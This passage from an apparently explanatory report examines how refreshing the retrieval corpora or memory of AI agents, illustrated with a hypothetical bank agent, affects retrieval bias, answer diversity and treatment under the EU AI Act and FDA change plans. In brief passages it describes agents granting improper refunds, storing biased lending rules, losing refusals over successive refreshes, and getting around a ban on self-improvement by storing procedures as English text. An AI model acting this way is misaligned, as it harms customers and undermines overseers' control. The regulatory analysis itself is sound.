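Earlier studies reported that vector-based retrievers tend to rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether training causes this bias. They mixed human passages with rewrites by Llama 2 and compared the same retrievers after different kinds of training. The table shows their results for one retriever, Contriever, on scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages. Each figure is roughly the percentage of queries for which the top result was a correct passage of the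 given type, human or AI-written.

| Further training | Abstracts, human | Abstracts, AI | Wikipedia, human | Wikipedia, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Human passages from the same collection | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| AI passages from the same collection | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Contriever initially favoured human-written text on both collections. Training it on MS MARCO, the most common training set for such retrievers, made it favour AI-written text. Training it on human-written Wikipedia passages gave it a strong preference for human-written text.

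According to the paper's abstract, MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards AI text, but the results are less uniform. After training, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and collection favoured AI text, but three of the eight had favoured it more strongly before. The evidence does support the broader claim that this type of retriever has no built-in preference.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Five retrievers trained on labelled search results favoured AI text on all 14, though not always by a significant margin. Among general-purpose models, GTE favoured AI text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12. The bank could therefore change how often its agent reads AI-written text just by switching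 retrievers.

It is less clear why retrievers prefer AI-written passages. Huang and colleagues point out that the passages marked as relevant in training data tend to be more predictable and to use more specific words, as AI-written passages do. But when Xion and Nejdl compared pairs of passages, retrievers preferred the more predictable one only about half the time. Training can't explain the BM25 results in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because BM25 isn't trained and only scores shared words.

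### Would a small curated corpus collapse?

The simulations lacked most of what protects a curated corpus, because no curator rejected articles and nobody published new human-written pages. The bank's agent also mainly handles questions that have one right answer. It should quote the same fee every time as long as the fee document stays in the corpus and takes priority. AI-written text is more likely to affect its answers to questions that the policies leave open, such as which account suits a student.

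A single document can have more influence in a small corpus. On the web, an AI-written article competes with many others for a place in the top ten, but only a handful of the bank's 698 documents may concern student accounts, so one help page drafted by the agent could be in the context for every answer on the subject. This resembles the second round of Replace One. With a monthly refresh, all 20 rounds of that simulation would take well over a year, but it took only one new article to raise the number of collapsed questions from 3 to 23.

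A release test that measures accuracy could miss this. The bank could add open questions to the test, ask each one ten times with each snapshot, old and new, and count the distinct recommendations. Fewer recommendations may be an improvement if the missing accounts no longer exist, so an employee would have to check what disappeared and why.

### Labels and cut-off dates

The bank can label everything its own agent writes, including drafts that staff have edited, and have the import job hold it back for review. For outside pages, it would have to rely on a detector. If 24% of the collected pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the human-written ones, about 3% of the remaining pages would still be AI-written. The chance that an answer using ten random pages includes at least one AI-written page would fall from 94% to 27%. Most of the remaining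 AI-written pages would not be the agent's own text, so the risk of collapse would be lower than 27%.

A detector also can't catch a person who gets a list of recommendations from a chatbot and then writes the article unaided, a problem Druck and Smith raise themselves. For the travel article, the source of the 90-day figure matters more than who wrote the text. A curator who traces the figure to the insurer's terms can add those terms instead of the article. A curator who can't trace it should leave the article out.

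The bank should be careful about showing authorship labels to the model. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such labels changed the quality of models' citations by 3–18%, and that three models favoured documents labelled as human-written. A publisher could exploit this preference by labelling AI-written text as human-written. The bank can avoid the problem by using the labels to filter documents before retrieval.

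A cut-off date would exclude more, because pages saved before 2022 contain very little AI-written text, but the date printed on a page does not reliably show how old its contents are. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for material on 393 forecasting questions and restricted the results to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the outcome. Publishers had updated old pages, sidebars linked to newer stories, and some timestamps were wrong. The curator would therefore need copies that an archive had saved before the cut-off. El Lahib and colleagues recommend something close to this but did not test it.

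A cut-off like this suits background material that rarely changes, such as an explanation of compound interest, but it could not work for card fees or new laws.

### When AI-written text improves a corpus

Excluding all AI-written text would also exclude some useful text. In *WRITEBACK-RAG*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write new passages for a Wikipedia corpus and add them to the original documents. This improved results in all 48 combinations of retrieval method, test and model, by 2.14 percentage points on average.

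Lu and colleagues' system first answered training questions with and without retrieved documents, and kept only the questions where the documents brought the model closer to a known correct answer. It then identified which documents helped individually, and the model merged those into one short passage without seeing the correct answer. The passages went into a separate index, so an operator can remove them without changing the original documents. Lu and colleagues ran this process once and did not test the effect of repeated rounds or whether answers became less varied.

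A refresh that adds either these passages or the travel article would count as learning in the narrow sense, since what the model did affected the new snapshot. In *WRITEBACK-RAG*, however, correct answers from outside the model determined which questions led to new passages. Nothing checked the travel article's 90-day figure, and publishing it made it look better supported without making it more likely to be true.

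The bank could hold its agent's help pages to a similar standard, accepting a draft only if each claim traces back to a policy document or to a resolved case whose outcome staff have checked. When a page needs updating, the agent should rewrite it from those sources instead of revising its last draft.

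## How do laws and proposed bans treat a corpus refresh?

A law can classify a corpus refresh by who wrote the new text or by how the agent's behaviour changes. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on the change in behaviour, but it has separate rules for systems that continue to learn. None of the Act's definitions mentions a retrieval corpus or an agent's memory, so applying the Act to either takes some interpretation.

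Laws and proposed bans may treat three versions of the bank's agent differently. The first searches outside documents that staff replace every month, such as laws and regulators' guidance. The second searches a corpus that staff refresh every month from tickets the agent couldn't resolve. The third writes its own memory after every conversation.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The Act's rules on modified systems cover only "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. Handling lost cards is probably not high-risk, so suppose the bank also uses its agent to assess loan applicants.

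These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, rewrites one paragraph of the article on assessments but leaves the rule on modified systems unchanged.

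### Is a new document a change to the system?

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling or using it. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

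It is debatable whether a refresh changes the system at all. The Act distinguishes training data, which developers use to fit a system's learnable parameters, from input data, which the system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. Retrieved passages fit the definition of input data. On that reading, adding a page about interest rates to the corpus modifies the agent no more than a new message from a customer does.

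The opposite reading is that the corpus is a component, because the operator installs it and it affects many conversations. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), partly supports this reading by listing the integration of additional data sources among the system-level changes that may alter a system's risks. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

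A reasonable compromise is to treat new text from an existing source, such as the regulator's latest guidance, as input, and a new source, such as the first batch of tickets, as a change to the system. But even an existing source can add a function, because the bank agent can call some tools only after reading about them. A refresh that introduced a tool for approving loans would give the agent a new function, and CERRE suggests treating new functions that create or increase risks as a sign that a change affects compliance.

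The distinction between training and input data also matters if the bank retrains its retriever on customers' ratings. Retraining uses those ratings to set the retriever's parameters, so they look like training data and would probably fall under the Act's data-quality rules. The indexed documents would not fall under those rules, even if they influenced the agent's answers more.

### Planning the refresh in advance

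Even a refresh that changes the system isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned for it. The bank could describe its monthly refresh in the initial assessment, including the permitted sources, the tests before each release and the results that would block it. It could do this for all three versions of the agent.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives a more specific exception for systems that "continue to learn". Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

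An agent that writes its own memory fits that description, while the agent with outside documents does not. The ticket corpus is less clear. It would pass the counterfactual test for learning, but employees write and approve the text, so it probably isn't "automatic" in the recital's sense. It probably would be automatic if a scheduled job turned tickets into guidance without review.

A provider cannot list in advance every rule that an agent will later write to its memory. CERRE reads the exception as covering changes in performance that come from user interactions, if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The bank might therefore specify that the memory can hold contact preferences but no lending criteria, and that the agent must still refuse at least 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests. A stricter reading would require the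 provider to describe the changes themselves. If a plan could simply say that the memory may change in any way, the rule would almost never apply to memory changes.

AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, restates the rule without explaining how it applies to document stores. It follows the recital in including changes that "may affect" compliance, whereas the definition in Article 3 requires that compliance "is affected". Almost any new lending document may affect the agent's accuracy, but far fewer will make the agent fail a requirement. The narrower test should prevail because the article is the binding text.

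### What a substantial modification costs

If a refresh counts as a substantial modification, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment. For credit assessment systems, the provider does this through internal checks, without an outside body. CERRE also cites EU product guidance that says a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects a modification does not affect. A bank that changed only its mortgage guidance might therefore have to repeat only some tests, though no independent body would have to check its choice of tests before release.

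If the bank bought the agent from a vendor and made the modification itself, the bank would become the provider. The 2026 amendment would then require the vendor to supply, where relevant, enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The vendor does not have this duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

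The effects of small refreshes could also add up. Suppose the agent refuses 495 of 500 harmful requests when the bank first assesses it, and each refresh loses two refusals and gains none. The monthly release test would not detect this, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance alone. After twelve refreshes, the agent would refuse 471 requests, and its failures would have risen from 5 to 29. Testing against the original snapshot as well as the previous one would reveal the decline.

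CERRE suggests that regulators consider a similar safeguard, a periodic check on whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification. It warns that this would add to providers' work. For the bank, the extra work would mostly be keeping the original snapshot and running one more set of tests.

### Outputs that return as inputs

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires its developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives.

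The agent with its own memory is the clearest case. If it wrongly treats irregular income as a sign of unreliability and stores that as a rule, it will apply the rule to the next self-employed applicant. An employee can pass on the same bias by copying the agent's reasoning from a ticket into the corpus. But this specific duty may not cover a refresh with human approval if such a refresh is not learning under the Act. The travel article with the invented 90-day limit would raise the same problem.

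That result is odd because the route makes no difference to the applicant. The general requirements on accuracy and robustness would still apply. Providers must also monitor their systems in use. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices with AI software. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits a plan with its application to market the device. It can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Some changes still require a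 new application.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan has three parts: the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

Whether a plan can cover a changed reference corpus is open to interpretation. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that an earlier draft concerned machine learning, but the final version covers AI-enabled software functions more broadly. If a device searches a corpus to produce its medical advice, the corpus is plausibly part of that function even though the model's weights never change. A manufacturer could then describe a refresh as a planned modification.

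A hospital could use the same three designs as the bank, though the bank's agent is not a medical device. A plan works well for an agent that reads published treatment guidelines, because the manufacturer can name the publishers, describe the tests and assess the harm from an outdated guideline. A corpus of cases that doctors corrected is harder to describe in advance, but the plan could still limit which cases enter and require validation of every release.

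An agent that writes its own memory fits the rules worst. The manufacturer has to explain how it will validate a change before implementing it, but the agent may use a new note in its next conversation. Either software would have to test each note before the agent could use it, or the manufacturer would have to hold notes back and release them in batches, which would turn the writable memory into a read-only corpus with a periodic refresh.

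The classifications in this table are interpretations, not rulings by either regulator.

| Version of the agent | EU AI Act, if high-risk | FDA-style change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside documents, refreshed monthly | Probably new input if the sources and functions stay the same; the provider can also plan the refresh | Good fit |
| Corpus refreshed from the agent's tickets | Probably a change to the system when first added; the provider can plan it; "learning" if the process is automatic | Possible, with validation of each release |
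| Memory that the agent writes | "Learning"; exempt from reassessment within limits set in advance; the feedback-loop duty applies | Poor fit unless notes are tested before use |

### What would a ban on self-improvement cover?

A ban on self-improving AI would have to define which parts of a system may not improve and through whose actions. The three example definitions below were written for this comparison, not quoted from any proposal.

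| An AI system may not... | Outside documents | Corpus from tickets | Agent's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| change its own weights | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| change its own weights, code or training | Allowed | Allowed | Written rules allowed, stored programs banned |
| get better at its work through its own experience | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

The definition based on weights is the easiest to apply, but it covers none of the agents in this comparison. That may be reasonable if the ban is meant to prevent runaway gains in the underlying model, since an agent that loses its memory store performs no better than it did at the start. But an agent can improve considerably without new weights, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on the banking tasks.

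Adding code to the definition would cover an agent like the one in *Memento-Skills*, which rewrites its own runnable skills. It would probably not cover the bank agent's WHEN–THEN rules, although a language model can follow a written rule much as a computer runs a short program. An agent could therefore get around the ban by storing the same procedure in English instead of code.

The broadest definition closes that gap but also covers ordinary maintenance. It would forbid adding the travel insurance brochure, which staff did because of the agent's failures. The AI Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out what needs correcting. A provider could hardly do this while banned from making any of the resulting improvements.

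Legislators could exempt changes that a person has approved. This would allow the brochure, but also a batch of a thousand agent-written rules that an employee approved with one click. Legislators would need to specify what the reviewer has to check.

The word "self" creates another loophole. Mistral Large improved by reading a store that Sonnet had written, and neither model had to change itself. A ban meant to cover memory should therefore name memory and apply to stores that one AI system writes for another.

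### Regulating who writes

A rule based on mechanism would restrict who may write to the agent's store. Its main advantage is that the bank knows before deployment whether it complies, and the regulator doesn't have to wait for harm or predict customers' questions. Such a rule would also limit the speed of change.

An inspector could verify much of this directly. They could try to write to the store from the agent's session, list every account and scheduled job with write access, and compare the snapshot's hashes from the start and end of the month. They could also trace a sample of documents to their sources. The inspector would also have to check for other places where the agent can save text, such as the notes field in a customer's record.

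But these checks reveal little about whether the contents are safe. A ban on agent writing would forbid a harmless note that a customer wants no calls before noon, but would allow the skewed satisfaction records that led models to grant improper refunds, because people wrote those records. It could also allow a nightly job to add lessons from the day's transcripts, unless the ban covered material derived from agents' work and the bank kept reliable records of where material came from.

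### Regulating the change in behaviour

A rule based on effect would cover the fraud guide, the ticket and the agent's own note equally, whoever wrote them. It would also leave developers free to choose their design. The AI Act's test for substantial modification is largely based on effect, with exceptions for planned changes.

A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, considers how to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. It describes measuring behavioural change directly, by comparing models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or indirectly, based on how a developer altered the model. A regulator could also use the direct comparisons to measure how a system's behaviour differs between two snapshots of a corpus.

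The number of changed answers alone would be a poor measure. A fee update might correctly change 100 of 1,000 answers, while a bad ticket might change only three, each revealing another customer's account details. The rule would have to specify which changes count, such as answering requests the agent used to refuse, wrong lending decisions or unequal error rates between groups of applicants.

To check compliance, an inspector could repeat the bank's release test with some unpublished questions added. The bank would need to keep both snapshots, their indexes, the retriever's settings and access to the same version of the model.

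The tests would have to include other systems that depend on the agent. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and others use its scores. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but a system that monitors patients after surgery may then perform worse because its developers validated it on the old scores. If the bank's agent rates loan applicants and another system uses those ratings to set credit limits, testing only the agent could miss the same kind of failure.

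A rule based on effect is hardest to apply to writable memory, because the agent may have changed its store by the day after the inspection. The two approaches therefore work better together. Write access could determine how often the bank must test the store and what records it must keep, while the test results could determine whether a change needs fresh approval. A test at each refresh might be enough for the outside documents. For the ticket corpus, the bank would also have to record which cases led to each document. If an agent writes after every conversation, the bank could save a snapshot of its memory each night and let the inspector choose which dates to test.
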